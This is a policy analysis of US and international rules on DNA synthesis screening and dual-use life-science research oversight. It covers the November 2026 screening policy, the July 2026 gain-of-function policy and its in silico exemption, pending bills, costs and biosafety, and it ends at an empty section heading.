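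The US health department published its first screening guidance in 2010. It was voluntary and covered only double-stranded DNA, the form in which suppliers usually sell whole genes. A 2015 review from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, still found that most suppliers were following it. In 2023 the department extended the guidance to RNA and shorter sequences, and to resellers, research institutions and the makers of benchtop synthesisers, which produce DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

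The Biden administration then made following the guidance a condition of federal life-science funding. Under its 2024 framework, which ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* summarises for the health department, funded researchers could buy only from suppliers that followed the rules. Suppliers declared their own compliance. The government had asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security to develop tests. Epstein and colleagues report that neither had done so when President Trump rescinded the underlying order in January 2025.

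The funding condition was due to begin on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They took 18 months, during which research institutions had no settled federal rule, although the large suppliers mostly kept screening.

### The policy of November 2026

The White House published the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026. It applies to anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these recipients will have to get synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

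To qualify, a supplier must send applicable orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) to a screener that NIST has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains research staff, adds that manufacturers, providers and resellers can meet these duties jointly, so a small supplier could leave the technical work to a specialist. The health and agriculture departments will publish the list of approved suppliers, so a university buyer can look up a company instead of investigating it.

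| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a supplier complies | The supplier's own declaration | Use of a screener verified by NIST, and a place on a public list |
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Checks on the buyer | Checks on the buyer, and a machine that refuses jobs a verified screener has not authorised |
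| Who reports | The supplier | The screener for flagged orders, the supplier for concerns it can't resolve |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |

The most important change is the move from self-declared compliance to verification. A supplier may honestly declare that it complies and still have poor screening software, and neither the supplier nor its customers would know. NIST will now write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them, and test screeners and suppliers with simulated suspicious orders. In 2020, companies told the health department that they applied the guidance inconsistently because there was no federal list.

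Benchtop synthesisers need separate treatment because no supplier sees what the owner makes. The 2024 framework controlled who could buy one. Under the new policy, the machine itself must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST has checked. Laboratories that bought a machine to avoid sending confidential designs over the internet may dislike this, but encrypted screening could address much of their concern.

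NTI reports that the policy ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government. A violator can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities will therefore have a strong reason to control purchases centrally. That should make compliance high, although some will probably add checks that the policy doesn't require.

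The government will phase the policy in over 340 days, so it takes full effect in October 2027. A delay at NIST would hold up every later step, because NIST has to finish its standards before it can verify screeners, suppliers need verified screeners before they can qualify, and researchers need qualified suppliers before they can buy.

### What the policy leaves out

The largest gap in the rule is that it doesn't cover private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The share of the risk that falls outside the rule could be much larger than 25%, because the people the rule covers have an employer, a grant and a biosafety officer, and someone who intends harm may have none of these.

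Under the policy, officials should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI finds that nothing enforces this. A supplier with both public and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but it doesn't have to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that companies will screen everyone. The large ones probably will, since many already do.

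Machines already in use are another gap. Gronvall notes that the controls apply to newly made synthesisers, and that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but does not require them to. The gap should shrink as laboratories replace their equipment, but that could take years. Subsidising trade-ins would speed this up, at a cost that depends on how many old machines are in use.

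Suppliers also have limited knowledge of one another's orders, so nobody knows everything a single customer buys. In 2004 the geneticist George Church proposed a clearinghouse as a partial remedy. It would examine suspicious orders and look for related ones at other suppliers. Central reporting of flagged orders under the new policy partly achieves this. Going further would mean collecting many companies' confidential orders in one place, which creates its own security risk. Mistrust between the United States and China also makes it hard to share information between the two countries.

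The policy also makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that the agency has a lot to do in a short time without being certain of getting the money. This concern deserves more weight than most of the others because the whole scheme depends on NIST's verified screeners, and the agency had not finished similar work under the Biden order when that order ended. A future president could also rewrite the policy, as the current president did with the previous one.

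Endy still calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Esvelt criticizes some vague wording but thinks the policy will make misuse harder.

### How well does the software find dangerous sequences?

*Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening* compares several screening tools on a shared set of test sequences, which lets a regulator set a minimum standard for all of them. Mehta and Hopkins call NIST's work on such benchmarks encouraging.

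AI design tools make screening harder because a new sequence may not closely resemble anything on a list. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues found that screening software missed some AI-designed versions of proteins of concern, and that updated software caught most but not all of them. Mehta and Hopkins conclude that standards should measure whether a tool can recognise what a sequence does, since a rule based on a fixed list could soon be obsolete. NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences in particular.

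Google DeepMind has proposed another aid, a watermark called SynthID Bio. A watermark is a hidden signal that software can detect, so screeners could use it to recognise sequences from participating AI tools. It would miss sequences from tools that don't add the signal, and most AI-designed proteins are harmless, so it could supplement the other checks but not replace them.

Whether screening works also depends on more than good software at the best suppliers. Sentinel Bio set four targets for 2030 in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Monrad and colleagues (2026) restate them in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. More than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic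 tests. Legitimate customers should still get genetic material cheaply and easily. Published information should leave bad actors unsure which suppliers are weak.

The first target looks distant. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so, and the biggest companies sell far more than the smallest, so the share of orders screened is surely higher than the share of suppliers known to screen. But security depends more on the weakest suppliers than on the average one. The public list of approved American suppliers also works against the aim of keeping weak suppliers hard to identify, although honest buyers could hardly comply without it.

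### The bills in Congress and the open letter

Only a law can reach all private buyers, and Congress has two bipartisan bills on the subject. Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector and say it contains a concrete means of enforcement. Twist and Ginkgo, two American biotechnology companies, have backed legislation of this kind. The House bill, H.R. 10197, is newer.

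NTI thinks each bill has strengths and wants their sponsors to merge them. In its view, the combined law should cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whether their customers are American or foreign and whether or not they have federal money. The Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year and review them every two years, while NIST would test the screeners. Leaving the technical details to agencies has an advantage over writing them into the law, because Congress rarely updates a statute as fast as biology changes.

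Neither bill had become law when NTI published its analysis on 12 November. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. NTI is already aiming for passage early in the next Congress. Even if that succeeds, a one-year deadline would make the Commerce rules due in early 2028, some months after the funding policy takes full effect.

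Supporters of a screening law made their largest public appeal in June 2026. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in a biotechnology trade magazine, called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials signed it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from a think tank that helped organise the letter, lists signatories including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, several Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

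The AI executives' signatures are the least surprising. Mandatory screening would make their models less dangerous at no cost to them, because the duty would fall on another industry. The DNA manufacturers' support is better evidence that the rules are workable, because the manufacturers would have to follow them. They have an interest too, since a law would bind the cheaper rivals that now skip the checks. Their interest mostly matches the public's, except in the case of a rule so expensive that only large companies could afford to follow it, which Mehta and Hopkins list among the risks.

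Despite wide support, none of the screening bills introduced in the House and Senate since 2023 has become law yet, and Congress has been passing unusually few laws of any kind. States have tried to fill the gap. A 2022 California law requires the state university system to write purchasing guidance that favours suppliers with safeguards, and legislators in California and New York have proposed broader requirements. Maryland's attempt failed in 2021, after a technology trade group argued that differing state laws would create a patchwork. That objection is fair, and it gives companies a reason to want a federal law soon.

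### Rules in other countries

Britain published guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024. It resembles the American guidance of 2023, and likewise asks customers to declare sequences of concern when they order. But it is voluntary, and in October 2026 Mehta and Hopkins reported finding no British equivalent of the American funding condition.

The European Union may end up with the strictest rules. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Unlike the requirement in the new American policy, this one wouldn't depend on who pays for the research. Mehta and Hopkins expect the act to be adopted in 2027. Its effect will depend on how well 27 governments enforce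 it.

New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would also make screening compulsory and leave the details to a regulator. It has stalled because of disagreement over its unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms. A short bill on screening alone might have passed more easily.

China and India have large markets but no national screening policy. Some big Chinese suppliers, including BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the IGSC and say they screen orders. Many suppliers elsewhere are in poorer countries, where Zakaria and colleagues think most governments have not considered a screening policy, rather than rejected one. Free software and technical help could help a lot there. Export controls already require suppliers in more than 50 countries to screen some foreign shipments, but in most places a supplier faces a penalty only if a regulator discovers that it sent dangerous material abroad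 without a licence.

American rules can reach some of these suppliers through trade. According to Mehta and Hopkins, buyers in the United States make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and a foreign company that wants to sell to federally funded laboratories will have to meet the new standards. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that domestic regulation could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. That seems optimistic for the November policy, because a foreign supplier could screen only its federally funded American customers. It would be more plausible under a law covering every supplier that sells to Americans, and even more so if the EU also adopts its act.

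### Costs and delays for customers

Most customers should notice very little, because they prove their identity once and the software then clears their orders automatically. But people who work with sequences of concern, many of whom are developing vaccines and diagnostic tests, have to explain their work and wait for someone to review it. The 2024 framework recommended that suppliers let customers declare such orders in advance and include their supporting evidence, which ought to save time. Suppliers could make the delays easier to judge by publishing how many orders they flag, how long each review takes and how many flagged orders turn out to be legitimate.

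Suppliers' screening costs come mainly from expert staff. Epstein and colleagues report that screening takes up a growing share of the price of DNA, because synthesis has become much cheaper and experts have not. As an invented example, suppose a company flags 1% of its orders and spends $100 reviewing each one. Screening then adds an average of $1 per order, which is 0.5% of the price of a $200 order but 5% of the price of a $20 one. Better software reduces the cost by raising fewer false alarms. An official list of sequences of concern also reduces it, because companies no longer have to compile their own.

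Esvelt expects the new policy to create a great deal of extra work for university biosafety staff as well. Much of it will probably come at the start, when institutions change their purchasing systems and find out which of their existing suppliers have qualified. A small college with one part-time biosafety officer will find this harder than a large university.

The benefit of screening could outweigh these costs even if it stops only a small share of attacks. Suppose that screening everywhere cost $50 million a year, also an invented figure. Righetti's comparison of deaths with money implies a value of $8 million per life, so screening would have to save about six lives in an average year to justify its cost. The forecasters' median estimate of a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths implies at least 300 expected deaths a year, and screening would need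 to prevent about 2% of them.

That estimate is fragile. The 300 deaths include epidemics from laboratory accidents, which screening would rarely prevent. A quarter of the forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.005% or lower, which means five or fewer expected deaths a year if an epidemic kills 100,000 people. At that risk, even perfect screening would not quite cover its cost unless an epidemic killed far more people than that. Nobody has measured what share of attacks screening would stop. The experts in the 2025 survey expected mandatory screening to reduce risk substantially, but only in combination with protected, closed AI models, so their answers don't show the effect of screening alone.

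Still, the required 2% is low enough that screening looks worthwhile on most of the published forecasts, and the case doesn't depend on how much AI helps attackers. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and would put more money into preparing for pandemics. Screening and pandemic preparation hardly compete for funds, since customers and suppliers bear most of the cost of screening. The main public expense is NIST's work on standards and tests, and fully funding that work is probably the cheapest way to make the November policy more effective.

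## How do governments oversee dual-use research now?

The United States oversees dual-use research mainly through conditions on its grants. In July 2026 it stopped funding experiments likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways, and promised a federal board to review borderline cases. By early December there was still no public sign of the board, so even research that the policy allows after review was on hold. The policy exempts research done entirely on computers, including building biological AI models, and has little power over companies that take no federal money. Canada and Britain regulate private laboratories directly, but their laws also focus on physical material.

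### From voluntary review to grant conditions

The modern argument about oversight followed the anthrax letters of 2001 and the making of poliovirus from synthetic material in 2002. Some politicians wanted the government to control what biologists published. In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, preferred to leave most of the judgement to scientists. Its committee, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved discussion before they began. It proposed that the university committees already reviewing genetic engineering for safety also review these experiments, with advice from a new national board. The government created the board, but for eight years it had no general policy requiring review of the seven kinds of experiment.

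This arrangement's weakness became obvious in 2011, when scientists announced they had made a bird-flu virus that could pass between mammals. The advisory board first saw the work as finished papers and advised two journals to leave out the details of the methods. Many influenza researchers objected that people who monitor wild viruses needed those details to recognise a dangerous change. The board had hoped the government could send the full papers to readers with a good reason to see them, but there was no system for doing so. In 2012 the board reversed its advice after reading revised versions, and the journals published both papers.

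By the time a paper reaches a journal, the researchers have done the work and many people may know the result. US policy therefore moved the review earlier, to the funding decision. In March 2012 the government told its agencies to look for seven kinds of outcome in research on 15 listed agents and toxins. Bird-flu researchers, who had voluntarily halted their work during the dispute, resumed it in January 2013. A month later the government released two more documents on risky research, which Yandell describes in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

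Each later administration changed the rules. In 2014, the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The first Trump administration let funding resume in 2017, provided that a health department panel weighed the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, critics have long argued that these policies failed to restrict the most dangerous work.

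The COVID-19 pandemic, and concern about US-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan, led the Biden administration to issue a new oversight policy in May 2024. It merged the earlier policies and, as NIH explained to grant holders, defined two categories of research, dual-use research of concern and work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), more studies would need special review than before, but the rules were narrower than a 2023 proposal that had alarmed many scientists.

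Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had criticised the government's approach for years, gave the 2024 policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer than the old guidance but that he was disappointed the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. In a New York Times article summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, other experts wrote that it was the strongest policy of its kind in the world, but they wanted Congress to extend it to research without federal money. They also wanted rules for AI tools that could help design dangerous microbes. The U.S. government had addressed computer models only in voluntary guidance.

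### Executive Order 14292

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime.

The order also stopped some research immediately. NIH said it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign organisations in countries of concern or in countries with inadequate oversight. It would suspend all other research that met the definition until a new policy was in place, and it would accept no requests for exceptions.

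In July 2025 ASM (2025), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations to protest against the suspension of dozens of grants, arguing that some of this research had long been essential to public health. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese republication of a news report, says that 40 projects were suspended and about half concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause the sudden pandemic that the order was meant to prevent.

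The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. The same executive order required separate rules on DNA orders, which did not come out until November.

### What the July 2026 policy bans

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies a test with two parts. The first is whether an experiment could bring about one of seven outcomes:

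1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable or better able to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The second part is whether the result could seriously harm society, for example by causing more hospital admissions than the health system can handle. Damage to farming, the economy, national security or the environment also counts. An experiment has to meet both parts, which should exclude much routine work. For instance, biologists often make harmless laboratory bacteria resistant to an antibiotic, which is unlikely to cause harm on that scale.

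The seven outcomes are almost the same as those in the 2012 policy, but they now apply to any microbe, toxin or infectious material that could do harm, rather than to a list of 15 agents. They also apply to mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules. Earlier policies mostly required extra review, but the government now refuses to fund the most dangerous work.

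How the policy treats a project depends on how likely one of the seven outcomes is, assuming that the result could seriously harm society:

| Likelihood of a listed outcome | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Technically possible but highly unlikely | No special federal review |
| More than trivial | "Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which needs institutional and federal review |
| A substantial risk, or the purpose or result of the work | No federal funding |

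A list of agents misses anything new, which is a serious fault when AI can help design unfamiliar organisms. But a researcher could check a list in a minute, whereas the new test requires a forecast. No number separates a "non-trivial" likelihood from a "substantial" risk, so two careful experts who both put the chance at 10% could disagree about whether the work needs a review or is banned. The boundary is even harder to find because a footnote calls for weighing the research's contribution to vaccines and drugs against the possible harm.

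### From the attestation to the federal board

The process begins with the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project. Before applying for federal money, she must decide whether her proposal meets either definition and attest to her answer in writing. An official at her institution must also certify that the application is accurate.

If the work may qualify for oversight, the researcher has to prepare an initial analysis of its risks and benefits with her institution's review committee. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If a federal agency is then interested in funding the project, the researcher and the committee must write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk.

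The new plan has to change the experiment so that it won't become dangerous gain-of-function research. Better containment alone is not enough, and neither is a large benefit. Under the 2017 framework, a panel could decide that a dangerous experiment was worth doing with enough precautions.

The agency sends the plan to a single federal board, which the policy calls an independent third-party review body. The board should make its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable". The 90 days start when the board receives the documents, so they don't include the months a university may spend preparing them. In a public health or agricultural emergency, or when the work is critical to national security, an agency can ask for a decision within 30 days.

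The board is only partly independent, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials will sit on it alongside outside experts. Still, one board for the whole government should be more consistent than separate agency reviews. It must publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations, which partly answers Lipsitch's complaint about secrecy in 2024.

Most researchers will attest that their work raises no concern. The funding agency checks those attestations for projects it may fund, and the board can also audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. At the full 25% rate, someone who made one false attestation a year for three years would have about a 58% chance of being audited at least once. But the board may not have the staff to audit that many. If it received 20,000 negative attestations a year, auditing 25% of them would mean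 reading about 20 every working day.

The penalties are as severe as those in the DNA policy. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. If a project unexpectedly turns into dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher has to stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

Severe penalties discourage false statements, but when the definition is vague, they also discourage honest work near its boundary. A young scientist who can't tell whether a project would pass may choose a different subject, and the board's reports won't include the experiments that people never proposed.

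### Where computer work stops and the policy starts

For AI, the most important part of the policy is its exemption for in silico research. Scientists can use federal money to build computational models and design new forms of biological agents, as long as they work only on computers. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that would meet either definition, including one designed on a computer.

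The only exception is work that involves an "entity of concern", meaning certain foreign countries, institutions or individuals. Two American universities could use a federal grant to train a model that designs viral proteins, but they could not do so with a laboratory in a country of concern. The exception suggests that the government sees some risk in this kind of research, but it regulates who takes part rather than what the model can do.

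There are good reasons to put the boundary at physical work. A computer file can't infect anyone, and a design still has to go through all the difficult laboratory steps. The boundary is also easy to recognise, whereas reviewing computational work would mean judging what someone might do with a model, and most models have many uses. A program that predicts how influenza might escape today's vaccines could help a manufacturer prepare the next one, even though vaccine escape is one of the seven outcomes. A ban that covered predictions could stop the work that keeps vaccines up to date, and it would give the board far more projects to review.

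The main argument against the exemption is that one person can build what another designed. If a federally funded group publishes a dangerous design, the policy would cover another federally funded group that wanted to build it, but not a private company without federal money or anyone abroad who doesn't depend on US grants.

The policy is also inconsistent about information. Its definition of serious harm includes an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that is dangerous in itself, and researchers planning laboratory work must consider informational risks. But the ban doesn't apply to purely computational projects, which produce little except information and can create the same hazard.

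Automation makes the boundary harder to use. Suppose a scientist applies for funding for a project in which an AI system proposes proteins, a robot makes the best ones, and the results are used to choose the next set. The project plainly includes physical work, so the policy applies. But she has to attest to the risk before the system has proposed anything, so she can describe limits on what it may make but not the designs. A 90-day review is also far too slow to check each round.

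On balance, the exemption is right for most computational biology and wrong for a few design tools. Those tools get no federal risk review, even when they are publicly funded. Evo 2's developers chose to leave human viruses out of its training data, but another team with a federal grant could include them. Most of the tools that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated riskiest are already fully open, so leaving the decision to developers has not kept such tools restricted.

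The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor biology and AI, including in silico research. It will do this instead of prohibiting funding for biological research that uses AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The group could propose new rules, but the policy gives it no power to stop a project. It would have to decide which criteria to use for weighing the benefits of computational research against its risks, and how to reduce the risk of publishing it while keeping science open. Both questions came up at a 2025 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity*.

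### Supporters and critics

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, is the policy's leading scientific supporter. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) calls it the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. He argued in the Wall Street Journal that some research is too risky to pursue, and that the whole biomedical field has to assess its risks, with scientists and funders accountable for doing so. HHS, the health department, promised in a joint statement to keep supporting research on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests.

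Lipsitch's criticism is more revealing because he has long wanted stricter controls. Now at Stanford University, he had cautiously supported the 2025 executive order, but he thinks the possible ways of implementing the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest of a news report. Agencies could read "substantial risk" so narrowly that they ban almost nothing, or so broadly that ordinary infectious-disease research stops.

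Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins biosecurity expert, was harsher, telling the same reporter that she thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. The text offers little evidence of that intention, since it explicitly protects the development of vaccines and drugs against biological weapons. Her worry about the policy's effect on research is better founded, because the earlier suspensions affected so much tuberculosis research.

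ASM (2026) says it supports strong oversight but finds the line between banned and reviewable research ambiguous. It expects the broad definitions and high penalties to weaken the country's response to outbreaks. The society represents scientists whose grants are at stake, so it has an interest in looser rules, but the rules don't distinguish "non-trivial" from "substantial", which supports its complaint. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

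People who control infections in hospitals also disagree. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Vangie Dennis, a nurse and consultant, praises the emphasis on careful oversight. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, thinks ending the funding removes the country's main defence. Brenna Doran, another consultant, asks what gap a new federal board would fill. One answer is the lack of independent review, because under the 2017 framework a health department panel reviewed projects that NIH, part of the same department, wanted to fund.

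Most of this disagreement is about the value of risky research, so better-worded rules would not end it. But clear examples would settle much of the argument about ambiguity. If agencies published 20 hypothetical projects and labeled each one banned, subject to review or exempt, scientists could compare their own projects with them.

### The missing guidance

Such examples would normally appear in the agencies' implementation guidance, for which the policy gives two deadlines. One section allows 180 days, until 16 January 2027, and another allows 120 days, until 17 November 2026. NIH uses the shorter period. The federal board was due within 90 days, by 18 October 2026.

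No agency appears to have published its guidance by early December. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes to research rules with entries up to 16 November, lists no agency guidance for this policy and records that the projects NIH had flagged were still paused. NIH can work faster, since it issued guidance on the November DNA policy eight days after the White House published that policy. But the rules on gain-of-function research are harder to write because they depend on scientific judgement about each project, while the DNA rules mostly specify where people can buy DNA.

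This delay prolongs the suspension under Executive Order 14292, which ends only when the guidance is out and the review system is in place. Until then, there is no working process for reviewing projects in the reviewable category, and those NIH has flagged as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research remain stopped. Some of the tuberculosis projects may turn out to be acceptable after well over a year on hold.

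Universities also have to set up their review committees and begin annual training by mid-January 2027, possibly before they know the standards. The law firm Butler Snow advises them to start preparing anyway. Two biosafety specialists, David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz, have drafted a white paper on how to implement the policy and asked for comments, according to the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter. That should help universities, but following unofficial advice won't protect them if an agency later interprets the rules differently.

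### More laboratory work could mean more accidents

The July policy covers a small class of unusually dangerous experiments. Laboratory accidents can happen in much more routine work with unmodified pathogens. In 1978, smallpox killed a woman who worked at a British medical school, and in 2003 and 2004 the SARS virus infected laboratory workers in several Asian cities. In Beijing, infected workers passed it to other people.

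In GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue that debate about AI and biology has focused too much on deliberate attacks. They expect AI to increase both the amount of biological work and the number of people attempting it. Most of that work will be beneficial, but more experiments mean more chances for something to go wrong. They are particularly concerned about "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, who mean no harm but work partly outside the normal safety rules.

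Newcomers matter because they may have more accidents per project. Suppose, using invented numbers, that experienced laboratories run 1,000 projects a year and 1% have an accident, causing ten accidents. AI then enables newcomers to run another 500 projects, of which 4% have an accident. That adds 20 accidents, so the total triples while the number of projects grows by half. If the newcomers were as careful as the experienced laboratories, the total would rise only to 15.

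This argument is plausible, but it is a forecast. AI could also prevent accidents by catching errors in a plan, and a robot that handles a pathogen can't become infected. So far scientists report that AI helps less with laboratory experiments than with other parts of research, so the extra laboratory work may not come for some years. Most accidents are minor, as Sudarshan and Hersman acknowledge, so a large rise in accidents would not necessarily cause a large rise in deaths. The total risk depends mainly on the few laboratories that handle contagious and deadly agents.

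The case for better biosafety doesn't depend on the forecast being right, because many of the measures also make misuse harder. Sudarshan and Hersman set four priorities:

- Users should have to show adequate biosafety before getting managed access to AI models with high-risk biological skills.
- A central registry should collect accidents and near misses in work that involves AI.
- Insurers, funders and investors should consider a laboratory's safety standards.
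- Automated laboratories should have containment standards and rules for when to halt an experiment.

The registry would fill the clearest gap. Nobody can tell whether AI is changing the accident rate without knowing the current rate. Near misses are useful data because they are much more common than disasters. People will report honestly only if a report doesn't automatically lead to punishment, so the registry should be separate from the body that imposes penalties. The biosafety requirement for AI access is more difficult because it makes sense for a company that wants to grow dangerous viruses but could exclude a computational biologist who has no laboratory to certify.

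The US is already revising its biosafety rules. The current NIH guidelines date from the 1970s and cover work with engineered or synthetic genetic material. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. According to NIH's summary of the changes, it would include natural agents that cause human disease. Laboratories would have to report any incident at the two highest of the four containment levels, and any escape that could put the community at risk. NIH accepted comments until 19 October and has not published a final version. The draft would close much of the gap in accident reporting at institutions that NIH supports, but it would not cover hobbyists or companies without NIH money.

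### Countries that regulate private laboratories

The United States has some rules for private laboratories. Anyone who holds certain listed pathogens or toxins must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, whatever their source of funding. Under the July policy, a university that receives federal life-science funding must also look for risky research among its privately funded projects and report it once a year. Institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the same procedures, although not doing so may count against them if they later apply for federal funding. According to the policy itself, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take a new law.

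Canada bases its oversight on the pathogen rather than on grant funding. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, organisations generally need a licence to work with all but the lowest-risk human pathogens, and this basic duty is the same for start-ups and public universities. Applicants planning research must explain how they will manage biosafety and biosecurity risks, including dual-use potential. Licence holders must also report accidents that may have infected someone, and the public health agency publishes national figures. Canada therefore already has part of the registry that Sudarshan and Hersman want, though without their focus on AI.

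Britain also regulates by activity. A company or university that works with genetically modified microbes must assess the risk and notify the safety regulator, and for the two highest-risk classes it needs consent before starting. A separate anti-terrorism law requires laboratories to tell the government if they hold listed pathogens or toxins, and lets the police demand better security. British rules are less direct about dual-use research, because the first law mainly aims at safety and the second at keeping dangerous material from people who would misuse it. Research funders do much of the checking for possible misuse, so a privately funded experiment may get a thorough safety review without anyone considering how the result could be misused.

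Canadian and British laws are more durable than American grant conditions. Since 2012, presidents have paused, replaced or rescinded US policy on this research several times without a vote in Congress, and laboratories have had to guess which rules would apply by the end of a five-year grant. A licensing law gives companies and universities the same duties and doesn't lapse when a new administration takes office, though it takes longer to pass and can burden small laboratories with paperwork. Researchers need neither the Canadian licence nor the British consent to design an organism on a computer.

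## What would a proportionate dual-use research policy look like?

Under a proportionate policy, reviewers would clear nearly all biology projects within days and spend their time on the few that could help cause an epidemic. The rules would apply regardless of who funded the work, and would cover a small class of computational projects that the July 2026 US policy exempts. Researchers would get firm deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. Congress would have to pass a law for much of this, but agencies could probably add a quick second check of flagged projects, one of the most useful parts, under the present policy.

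### A test in four steps

A restriction on research is proportionate if it passes four steps:

1. The rule serves its aim, which here means making a serious biological harm less likely or less severe.
2. No milder rule would achieve nearly as much.
3. The burden on researchers and the public fits the size of the risk.
4. Officials revise the rule as the evidence changes.

Courts in Germany and the European Union use something like the first three steps to judge laws that limit people's rights. The fourth step matters more for AI than for most subjects, because a rule written around one year's models can be out of date by the next. Chan and colleagues come close to this test in their published proposal on AI and biology. They want reviewers to consider a project's intended use, its safeguards and any safer alternatives before the work begins and again as it continues.

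A ban on publishing any biological AI tool would fail the second step, because restricting only the riskiest tools would give most of the same protection. Voluntary guidance that most companies ignore burdens no one, but it is too weak to achieve its aim. The Belfer Center considers both mistakes threats to national security, since heavy rules slow medical research and weak ones could permit catastrophic misuse.

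### Coverage and triggers

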